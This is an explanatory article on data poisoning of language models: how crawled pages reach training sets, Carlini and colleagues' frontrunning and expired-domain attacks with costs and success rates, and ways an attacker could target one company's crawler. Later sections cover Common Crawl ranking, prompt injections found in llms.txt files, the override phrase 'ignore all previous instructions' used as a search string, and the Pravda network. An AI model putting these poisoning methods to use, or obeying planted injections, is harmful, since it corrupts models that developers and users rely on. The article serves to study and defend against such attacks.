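# Proprietary AI Crawlers and Common Crawl as Entry Points for Web Poisoning

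## How a web page becomes training data

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on text from the public web. They either collect this text with crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save a copy of each page they reach, or download an archive of pages that someone else has crawled. These collections contain billions of pages. Nobody reads them all, and the developers don't know the people who wrote them.

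Data poisoning means planting material in such a collection to change how the finished model behaves. A poisoned document might repeat a falsehood about a company, or pair an odd phrase with gibberish so that the model produces gibberish whenever a user types the phrase. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites attacks that worked with as little as 0.001% of the data corrupted. That would be 40,000 documents in a corpus of four billion, but more recent experiments with language models needed only about 250.

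Carlini and colleagues point out that hundreds of earlier papers assume the attacker can already alter the training set, then study what harm follows, how to hide the tampering or how to stop it. Few examined how the bad data would get into the set. They offer this gap as one explanation for why, as far as they knew in 2023, nobody had yet carried out a real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. How bad data gets in depends largely on the entry point, meaning the crawler, archive or index through which a page first reaches a developer's data.

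### The path of one page

An ordinary page, such as a retired mechanic's notes on repairing old sewing machines, published on her own small site, can become training data only after a crawler discovers it. Crawlers mostly find new pages by following links from pages they have already found, so they may take a long time to reach notes that nobody links to, or never reach them.

The crawler then fetches the page by sending a request to the mechanic's server, much as a browser would. The request includes a user agent, a line of text that names the program. The user agent OpenAI lists for its training crawler contains "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the bot. Nothing in the exchange verifies the name. Anybody can write a program that calls itself GPTBot, and an operator who wants to go unnoticed can send an ordinary browser's user agent. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*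 (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI chatbots sent browser user agents when they looked up pages.

The server also receives the request's IP address, the numerical network address it came from. This is much harder to fake because the server sends the page back to that address. OpenAI publishes the addresses that each of its bots uses, and GPTBot's list contained 21 blocks of addresses in August 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A visitor that uses GPTBot's name and comes from one of those blocks is almost certainly GPTBot. If the address is not on the list, the visitor could be anyone, including OpenAI using an unlisted address.

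Site owners use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site, to tell named crawlers which parts to leave alone. The convention dates from 1994. The formal standard, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, but that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the page.

A poisoner wants to be crawled, so robots.txt matters to an attacker mainly through how other sites use it to keep crawlers out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites it covered turn away the crawler of Common Crawl, the public archive that many developers share. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a common opt-out from AI training, as Cooper (2026) recounts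 in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. The proposal, set out in Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses ordinary robots.txt entries, so a site could address all the participating companies at once. If careful publishers withdraw and attackers do not, planted material could plausibly make up a somewhat larger share of the remaining text, but this is a guess, and the size of the effect would depend on who withdraws.

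Suppose the mechanic's page was open to every crawler and one has saved it. The saved copy contains menus, scripts and footers as well as some sentences about bobbins, and a program has to extract the sentences. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the process from this point on. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models. The developers began with 104 of Common Crawl's archives, the last from December 2024. The table shows how the web documents moved through their pipeline.

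| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl archives, text extracted | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The first filtering step removes the most pages and is the crudest. Fixed rules drop sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, pages with stock spam phrases, and pages that are not in English. None of these rules tests whether a page is true, so the sewing-machine notes would probably pass, as would a well-written page of false claims about sewing machines.

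Next, the developers removed duplicates, keeping one copy of each text. The archives hold many copies of the same text, partly because Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same sites. When pages differed only slightly, such as in a header or footer, the developers kept the most recently crawled version. A text pasted unchanged onto a thousand sites therefore counts about once after this stage.

The developers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 grades of quality. The quality score came from a small classifier trained to distinguish collections of answered questions and chatbot conversations from a sample of general web text, and pages that resembled the former scored well. To decide how much of each topic to include, the developers trained many tiny models on different blends and compared the results, then increased the shares of science, mathematics and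 software. Within each topic, they discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In their published example, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times. A poisoned document that scored well at this stage would therefore appear in the training data more than once.

Finally, the developers mixed the web text with academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics, and Wikipedia. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

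The mechanic's chances were about one in eighty, since 3.15 billion of the 252.6 billion documents made it into the mix. That understates the odds for any particular text, because most of what deduplication removed was extra copies of something it kept. Without the duplicates, the odds are nearer one in twenty, which is the share that passed the rules (15.4%) multiplied by the share of the deduplicated pool that went into the mix (about a third). This figure is an average over the whole web, including junk and foreign-language pages, so a readable page in English should do better.

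Training is roughly a single pass over the mix. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more likely. The page is then no longer used, but what the model learned from it is spread across the weights, where nobody can look it up or delete it.

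Other developers process the same archive differently. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a mid-sized model, the developers took Common Crawl data up to October 2025, used a different extraction program, kept Chinese as well as English text, blocked known malicious domains, and added a classifier for sensitive content and two quality filters built from existing language models. The mechanic's notes could pass one of these pipelines and fail the other. Still, the pipelines differ less than the number of tools suggests. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes its own pipeline, describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as "largely homogeneous" in their core design. An attacker who has read the public descriptions can therefore guess the outline of an unpublished pipeline fairly well, but not the thresholds that determine whether a given page is kept.

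### Poisoning and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat claims from a web page that its model never trained on. In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his own site that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a nonexistent championship. Futurism reported that within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to users. Anthropic's Claude did not treat the ranking as true.

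The chatbots had looked up the hot dog page while answering, which is called retrieval, rather than learning its contents in training. Seiden and colleagues describe two forms of retrieval. The chatbot may use an index of pages that the company or a search engine has already stored, or it may send a program to fetch the page on the spot. In both cases, the text enters the model's working context for that one answer and does not change the weights.

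Training is far slower. The Olmo 3 developers stopped collecting web text at the end of 2024 and published their report about a year later; for JoyAI-LLM Flash the gap was some six months. It is also much harder to undo. As Fox (2026) explains in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, a site that blocks a search crawler drops out of the index as the index refreshes, whereas a site that blocks a training crawler affects only future training, and what the model has already learned stays in it. (Dropping out can take a while. Seiden and colleagues found chatbots returning stored content from sites that had gone offline.)

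If a chatbot repeats a claim the day after it was planted, that is not evidence of poisoning, because the chatbot may have retrieved the claim from the web. Tests for poisoning therefore have to rule out retrieval. However, the same crawl can supply pages for both training and retrieval. OpenAI has a separate crawler for each, but says it may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers.

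### Two routes, and two kinds of attacker

A page can reach a training set through a shared public archive, mainly Common Crawl, or through a developer's own crawler. Many developers use both. In the Olmo 3 corpus, the web pages came from Common Crawl and the academic papers came from AI2Bot, the developer's own crawler. AI2Bot started from academic sites and paper repositories, identified itself by name, obeyed robots.txt and did not go behind paywalls. An ordinary page, such as a mechanic's notes, could therefore have entered the corpus through Common Crawl but had practically no chance of entering through AI2Bot. AI2Bot collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after processing, and they make up 13.6% of the final mix.

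There is a variant, common for images, in which a dataset consists only of a list of addresses and each developer downloads the contents afresh. Carlini and colleagues showed that whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. For $60 they could have taken over 0.01% of either of two large image collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They assumed an attacker with little skill, little money and no inside knowledge, who nevertheless knew which addresses the dataset would draw on, because the list was public. Take that last assumption away and the attack becomes a good deal harder to plan. A developer's own crawl usually does take it away, and how much protection this gives is the question in all the cases that follow. Five things need asking of each:

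1. What decides which pages the crawler takes? It may be a published score, a list of starting sites or a rule that no outsider has seen.
2. When does it take them? If the date is predictable, a poisoned page need only be in place on that date. Otherwise it has to stay up, and escape notice, for as long as it takes.
3. What filtering follows, and does the attacker know about it?
4. What feedback does an outsider get? A server log shows that a crawler fetched a page. It does not show whether the developer kept the page, still less whether a model learned from it.
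5. How many developers does the route reach?

How much the last question matters depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers would be content to corrupt any model, such as a vandal or a propagandist who wants a claim to appear in as many chatbots as possible. A shared archive is close to ideal for them because one planted page may reach every developer who downloads the archive, and the attack works if even one of them fails to filter the page out.

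An attacker may want to poison one company's model, perhaps because a rival sells it or a particular government relies on it. Getting a page into other developers' training data doesn't help if the target company's filters catch it. It may even do harm, because each additional developer who holds the text might notice it and raise the alarm. The company's own crawler therefore looks like the better way in. The company usually keeps what its crawler collects to itself, and a site that recognises the crawler by its user agent or IP address can show it a page that no other visitor sees, which is called selective serving. But the company has disclosed little about which pages its crawler chooses or when it visits them, and the attacker has no public archive in which to check whether the page was included.

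## The Wikipedia snapshot study: what a predictable schedule gives an attacker

Wikipedia gives an attacker a predictable schedule and a public archive, which a company's own crawler does not. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on set dates, and anyone can download one to check what it includes. Carlini and colleagues used this public information to estimate how often an outsider could get an edit into a training set.

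The study assumes an attacker who knows only the published list of addresses and can change the content at a small number of them, but can't add addresses or rewrite the accompanying captions. It also assumes that everyone who compiles or downloads the data is honest. It describes two attacks. One exploits the time moderators need to notice a bad edit. The other works because people who download files from a list of addresses rarely check that the files match what the list's makers saw.

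### Frontrunning

English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger text collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment would rarely be on the page when somebody copied it. Developers can download Wikipedia's text as an official snapshot, known as a dump. If a dump includes a vandalised sentence, the sentence stays in that file even after editors repair the live page. Frontrunning means making a bad edit shortly before the page is copied, so that moderators have little time to undo it first.

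At the time of the study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a run had started. The programs kept much the same pace each time, so a program that reached an article nine hours into one run would reach it about nine hours into the next.

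The snapshots don't record when each article was copied, so the researchers estimated it from the edit history. If a snapshot includes an edit from 2 p.m. but lacks one from 7 p.m., the article was copied between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow that window, because the program copied articles in order. The estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the following snapshot were accurate to within about half an hour.

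The researchers went through 18 months of English Wikipedia edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, to find out how long a bad edit survives. They identified reversals by looking for the comments editors typically leave when they undo an edit, then measured the time between each reversal and the edit before it. About 32% of these reversals took more than an hour.

An attacker can fail by editing an article after the snapshot program has copied it, or so early that moderators undo the edit before then. For each article, the researchers calculated the chance that one well-timed edit would avoid both problems. The average across the encyclopedia was 6.5%.

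They meant this as a conservative estimate. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made by the earliest time the article might have been copied and would have lasted past the latest. But they ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block accounts, and they chose the best timing with hindsight.

Carlini and colleagues call 6.5% orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks had needed. The comparison is generous because it assumes that someone vandalises every article in the encyclopedia. More recent experiments with language models needed about 250 poisoned documents. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take some 3,800 bad edits in about a day, and volunteers would surely notice. A handful of edits about one obscure subject would attract far less attention, but the study didn't test on text whether so few would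 change a model.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and got success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these, 22 looked more exposed than the English edition. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an attacker can more easily predict when its articles will be copied. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with little other text. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Automated help for moderators is uneven across languages. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a system trained on data from the 47 most edited languages.

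All these figures are estimates from records. The researchers thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for an experiment, so they made no edits, and nobody observed a planted sentence reach a model through a snapshot. They also timed only edits that somebody eventually undid. A wrong but plausible date in a little-read biography may stay up for years, so an attacker would not need to time that edit to a snapshot.

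An attacker using this route gets unusually good feedback, because the finished snapshot is public and can be searched for the edit. But everyone who downloads that month's file gets the same text, so the attacker can't target particular developers, and can't tell who has downloaded it. Not all developers get Wikipedia's text from the snapshots, either. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, wrote that the text perhaps reaches language models more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl, which has its own schedule.

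### Split-view poisoning

The second attack doesn't depend on timing. The attacker buys expired domains that appear in an image dataset distributed only as a list of addresses and captions. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. The study calls this split-view poisoning because later users of the list see different images from the ones its makers saw.

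Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. The older lists had the largest shares of images on expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, the share was 6.48%, compared with 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B, which came out in 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

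At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year would have cost $60. An attacker would do this by buying expired domains that the datasets link to. This doesn't work on a collection that contains the text itself, such as a Wikipedia snapshot, because it has no expired domains to buy.

To see whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged visits for a year, starting in August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers and other unrelated visitors. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met both conditions. An attacker could have poisoned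 any of them, but the researchers' server answered every image request with "not found".

The researchers could also recognise anonymous crawling in the logs by a program that identified itself as a browser, because they had the list of images it was downloading. About 77% of the traffic claimed to come from a version of Firefox released in February 2020, which is the user agent built into img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading image lists. Most downloaders also requested the pictures in the order of the published list, which is random, so hardly anyone would follow it by accident.

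They then tested whether buying domains would be enough to change a model. They used CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Because an attacker can't alter the captions, the researchers looked for existing ones that already mentioned the word they were targeting. To make the model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, for instance, they found 1,000 entries with captions that mentioned apples and images hosted on cheap expired domains. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images with the unrelated picture. They did this for ten words, and in six cases the trained model gave the picture the wrong label.

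A parallel test used ten harmless pictures and captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The aim was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat the pictures as indecent. This worked for about nine of the ten. Each picture took up 0.00025% of the dataset. The percentages are rough because there were only ten pictures per test and a single trained model, but each test poisoned only a tiny share of the dataset, using domains that cost at most $1,000 in total.

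To check whether anybody had already done this, the researchers searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In the Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) dataset they found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

The study's broader remark that no real attack on web-scale data was known is less accurate now. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a feed that produces documents with planted errors, such as a version of the Python programming language that doesn't exist. The researchers couldn't trace the spread of these errors by searching the web for them, because the feed generates new ones for every request. Each error they confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents, so they had to rely on crawl records instead.

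### What hiding the order is worth

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash. This is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the list gives a hash for each picture, the downloader can throw away any picture that doesn't match its hash.

This stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals from 2018. The other 1.8 million had changed, as happens when a site resizes or recompresses its images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same problem. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it.

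Hashes do nothing against frontrunning. The snapshot really does contain the vandalised article, so the hash will match.

The study proposes two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a whole day. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If a bad edit lasts exactly that long, and its article is equally likely to be copied at any moment in the 24 hours, the chance that the snapshot includes the edit is 2.5/24, or about 10%. About 90% of articles would therefore be protected.

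In this sum the attacker still knows the date of the snapshot, the articles it will include and how moderation works. Only the order is secret, so the result puts a value on hiding that one fact. An attacker who knew the exact minute of copying would nearly always succeed, and the random order would cut this to about one attempt in ten. The attacker in the study was less precise, with an edit landing within about an hour of the copying on average, and 32% of reverted edits lasted longer than an hour. For that attacker the secret order makes the attack only about three times harder. (The 6.5% estimate doesn't belong in this comparison, since it counts every uncertainty about the timing against the attacker and the 10% does not.)

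Reversal times also vary widely around the 2.5-hour average. By the study's figures, editors undid half of the bad edits within five minutes but left a tenth of them up for more than a day. A snapshot will include any edit that stays up for the whole run, regardless of the order in which it copies pages. The calculation assumes that the attacker gives up after the first reversal, but someone with spare accounts could keep restoring the edit.

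The other proposal is to make the snapshot, hold it for a day or so, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time before releasing it. Lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. On paper, holding the snapshot protects about as well as shuffling it, and it doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knew the entire schedule would still have to get past a day of review.

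Carlini and colleagues say that neither change would end the problem. Attackers could pick articles with little activity, or languages with few moderators. They could also make changes that look harmless to a human reader and affect only a model. Common Crawl is even harder to protect, because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with, and web pages legitimately change all the time. The study suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to corrupt many of them.

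### The reviewers' objection

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, accepted the paper. In their published comments, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and that the paper therefore reveals no fundamental flaw in any established defence.

In their reply, the researchers agreed that the attack requires the hash checks to be missing, and added that they are missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". Three more datasets had come out without hashes after their paper first appeared. They compared the attack to SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases that has a complete remedy but still works wherever programmers don't apply it. They explained that people leave the hashes out because checking them would shrink CC3M to a third of its size, and many developers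 would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

The reply is stronger on the question of how poison gets in, because an attacker can exploit a hole whether or not it is new to science. The study also supports the reply with evidence that nearly all the programs people used to download FaceScrub and PubFig, two of the face datasets, ignored the hashes that came with them. The objection also applies to only half of the paper, because integrity checks don't prevent frontrunning.

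### What has changed since

Six of the ten image datasets now publish hashes, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, but each user has to switch it on.

The original LAION-5B is no longer available. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that its maintainers released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of the listed images has become unavailable. Some of those dead links are presumably on lapsed domains, so a buyer may well have more domains to choose from now, and the $60 is best read as a historical price.

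Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to publish files from a new system alongside the old ones and to drop the mid-month run. A reply to The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem*, a complaint from the operator of an editing bot, confirms that the runs used to start on the 1st and the 20th and now start only on the 1st. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the engineers' aims as a guaranteed level of service and the retirement of the old export. Neither of the study's timing defences appears in these entries.

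The new system could still disrupt the published attack. The old programs went from article to article, but the new one works from a stored table of every page's current text. Engineers refresh the table daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, and the system writes it out to files on the 1st of the month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. If every article in a file comes from the same refresh, an article's place in the queue no longer matters and the whole encyclopedia has one cut-off. That would help an attacker who knew the hour of the cut-off, but an attacker who didn't would lose the half-hour precision that the study measured.

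The old system still produces pages-articles, the file that holds the text of the articles, and the engineers said they had no plan to remove it. Developers who prefer finished web pages to Wikipedia's editing code can get regularly updated copies from the foundation's commercial service, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*. So even at the best documented entry point, an outsider has to guess which copy a developer took and from which month.

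Developers could also apply the holding period themselves. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset about how French Wikipedia's editors police the site, starts from the full edit history of 1 April 2026 and sets aside edits that were undone. It finds them by looking for versions of an article identical to one of the previous 15. This method would miss a frontrunning edit in a single snapshot, because editors reverse the edit after the snapshot is taken. The next month's history would contain both the edit and its reversal, so a developer who can wait a month could remove the edit without Wikimedia's help.

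## Common Crawl: a crawl anyone can inspect

Few web pages have Wikipedia's edit history or its volunteers. Ordinary pages that end up in openly documented training sets usually get there through Common Crawl, a non-profit with about 18 staff that has collected web pages since 2008 and makes them available for free. It publishes a new archive roughly once a month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed data.

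The organisation's crawler, CCBot, runs on the open-source program Apache Nutch. It identifies itself in its user agent and obeys robots.txt. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it also slows down when a server is struggling or a site's robots.txt specifies longer gaps between requests. Common Crawl warns that other crawlers falsely identify themselves as CCBot. The real CCBot uses dedicated IP addresses, and a site owner can look up an address to see whether it belongs to Common Crawl.

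### How CCBot chooses pages

The web has far more pages than CCBot can fetch in a month, so Common Crawl ranks sites by how well other sites link to them. Its main measure is harmonic centrality, which it uses alongside PageRank, the measure that made Google's search engine famous. Common Crawl gives the formula for a site v as

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other site u,

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path adds nothing.

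Common Crawl describes the direction of these paths inconsistently. In an article for search marketers, Common Crawl (2026) describes a high-scoring site as one that can reach many others in a few links. Taken literally, this means anyone could raise their site's score by linking to Wikipedia and Facebook. But Common Crawl also advises site owners there to seek links from well-connected sites, which makes sense only if the paths lead towards the site being scored. The example below counts paths in that direction.

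Suppose five small sites link only to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to ten sites, including the retired mechanic's site about sewing machines. A spammer has set up three sites that link only to his main site. The newspaper is one link away from the mechanic's site and the five small sites are two links away, so her site scores 1 + 5 × 1/2 = 3.5. The spammer's main site scores 3, because his three other sites are each one link away from it.

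PageRank treats links as votes and divides each site's vote among all the sites it links to. The formula is PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u), summed over the sites u that link to v, where L(u) is the number of u's outgoing links. In a simplified version, every site starts with one point of its own and passes on its total in equal shares to the sites it links to.

| Site | Harmonic centrality | Simplified PageRank |
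|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Mechanic | 1 + 5 × 1/2 = 3.5 | 1 + 6/10 = 1.6 |
| Spammer | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The spammer wins on PageRank because each of his sites gives him its whole vote, while the newspaper splits its vote ten ways. Harmonic centrality doesn't split votes, and it also counts the sites that link to the newspaper toward the mechanic's score. A spam site that nobody links to adds only itself to the spammer's score. This is why Common Crawl says harmonic centrality is harder to game with link farms, which are groups of sites that exist only to link to another site.

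In this tiny web, the spammer could overtake the mechanic by adding one more site, but on the real web he would need a great many. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026 has 119.7 million domains. If half of them (an invented share) were within three links of a large hub, a single link from that hub would give a site at least 15 million points, and a spammer would need about 15 million domains to match it.

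The weakness of the same sum is that one link from a hub counts for so much. An attacker can also put text on a high-ranking site without owning it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines automated comments on other people's pages. CCBot may collect these comments along with the page.

According to Common Crawl's article, a high score leads to more frequent crawling, more appearances in the archives and so a greater presence in training data. The last step is doubtful, because developers usually remove duplicates. However, frequent visits do make CCBot more likely to pick up a new page soon.

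### What outsiders can know in advance

Common Crawl publishes dates and totals with each release. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), CCBot collected that month's pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August, and 0.7 billion of the URLs were new to the archive. The release, published on 24 August, includes the raw server responses, the text extracted from them, the robots.txt files and a record of failed requests. Common Crawl also publishes its site rankings and an index of every captured page. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of some of this data, notes that anyone can search the index from a laptop with ordinary database queries.

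An attacker can therefore expect a crawl every month but cannot know which day CCBot will reach a given page. The July 2026 crawl took nearly three weeks. This uncertainty would make it hard to time a Wikipedia-style edit, which might last only an hour, but it matters little to someone who owns the site and can leave the page up all year.

It is harder to predict which pages CCBot takes from a site. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits slow-changing ones less and less often. The mechanic's notes could be missing from the November archive because CCBot has never found them, or because it saved them two years ago and estimates that they won't change. A site can offer crawlers a sitemap, a file that lists its pages, but a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* says that CCBot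 crawls only a percentage of sitemap links, and only for "important" domains.

For example, Common Crawl reported that for April 2017 it added 390 million addresses that were at most two links from the home pages of the 16 million top-ranked hosts. The total also varies from month to month, which Common Crawl attributes to changes in the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems.

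Even Common Crawl's own researchers have to estimate how much of the web they are getting. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, do this by comparing successive crawls. In the simplest model, a share α of addresses survives from one crawl to the next, and each crawl catches a random share c of those that exist. The share of one crawl's addresses that reappears k crawls later is then c × α^k. If 54% reappeared in the next crawl and 48.6% in the one after, α would be 48.6/54, or 0.9, and c would be 0.54/0.9, or 0.6. (These percentages are made up.)

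Three Common Crawl engineers estimated the same two quantities in a second way, using domains captured from 2020 to 2025, and got different answers. Their data fitted better when they assumed a lasting core of sites surrounded by a shell of others that come and go, and even the shell wasn't uniform. An average coverage figure is therefore a poor guide to one new, obscure site's chances of being captured.

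### Who can search the archive, and for what

Common Crawl gives an attacker better feedback than almost any other crawler. Anyone can type an address into its index, see whether a given archive includes it, and open the saved copy. Marketers already do this. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) offers them a free guide with five checks that take about 90 minutes, partly because hosting and security services now block AI crawlers by default without the site's owner noticing. The checks work equally well for an attacker, but they don't show whether any developer kept the archived page.

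The defender can open the same files. Selective serving is riskier for the attacker here because the page shown to CCBot is stored in a public archive, where anyone can compare it with the live site. A developer also has time to check, since months usually pass between crawling a page and training a model on it.

Common Crawl tried such a search in the summer of 2026 and reported it in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). An llms.txt file is where a site can offer language models a short guide to its contents. CCBot requested the file from about 5.2 million randomly chosen hosts, along with some known to have one, and requested a longer version from a smaller group. Discarding empty responses left 584,107 files. One query of the index, costing about $0.30, located them all in the archive.

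They then looked for prompt injections, which are instructions to an AI system that reads the page, hidden or placed there without its user's knowledge. A prompt injection is usually meant to work during retrieval, so it isn't training-data poisoning, but a defender would hunt for poisoned documents in much the same way. The search flagged ten serious cases, few enough for the researchers to read them all. Four were genuine:

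- a security researcher's clearly labelled trap
- a request that the reader become a catgirl
- a joke about poisoning crawler logs
- an order to bark like a dog and fetch another file

The other six were harmless, including two pages of a blog explaining how language models work. Milder attempts at influence were more common. The researchers found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the site's product, and 3,793 that only steered the reader towards certain pages.

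They describe their counts of abuse as lower bounds, because their searches for fixed phrases could have missed abuse worded differently. The searches also produced false matches. In the search for gambling spam, "slot" matched text about appointment slots, a football manager and a Danish castle. Three rounds of corrections cut the apparent share of gambling files from 2.02% to 0.96%.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched ordinary pages on a much larger scale. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. Using automatic grouping and manual review, they confirmed 12,075 of these on 9,676 pages from just 285 hosts. Collecting the data took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers, so searching the pages themselves takes much more computing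 time than searching the index.

The old archives remain available, so researchers can also measure change over time. Google's security researchers repeated a similar scan on several archives and found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But most of what they saw looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

All three searches relied on phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which rarely occur in innocent text except in writing about prompt injection. A poisoned document needn't contain such phrases. If it gives the wrong tension setting for a sewing machine, a defender would have to know the right setting or already suspect the site to find it. The attacker can search for the page much more easily because he knows its address.

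### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison models through the open web is the work of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers filtered the network out, gives some of the background. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them, and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that AI systems were the likely audience.

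The strongest count of these pages in Common Crawl is in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The researchers compared the sitemap of the network's English-language site with Common Crawl's records and found 37 of its articles in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If all 40,000 had been in the single archive for November 2025, they would have made up fewer than two of every 100,000 pages. The site was growing much faster than the number of captures, so even a site that wants CCBot to visit has only some of its pages captured.

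DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt and sitemap, which make it easy to crawl, and suggests that CCBot's rating of the site had risen. Links from Wikipedia may have helped. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites across 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Wikipedia is one of the highest-ranked domains in Common Crawl's graph, so links like these tend to raise a site's harmonic centrality.

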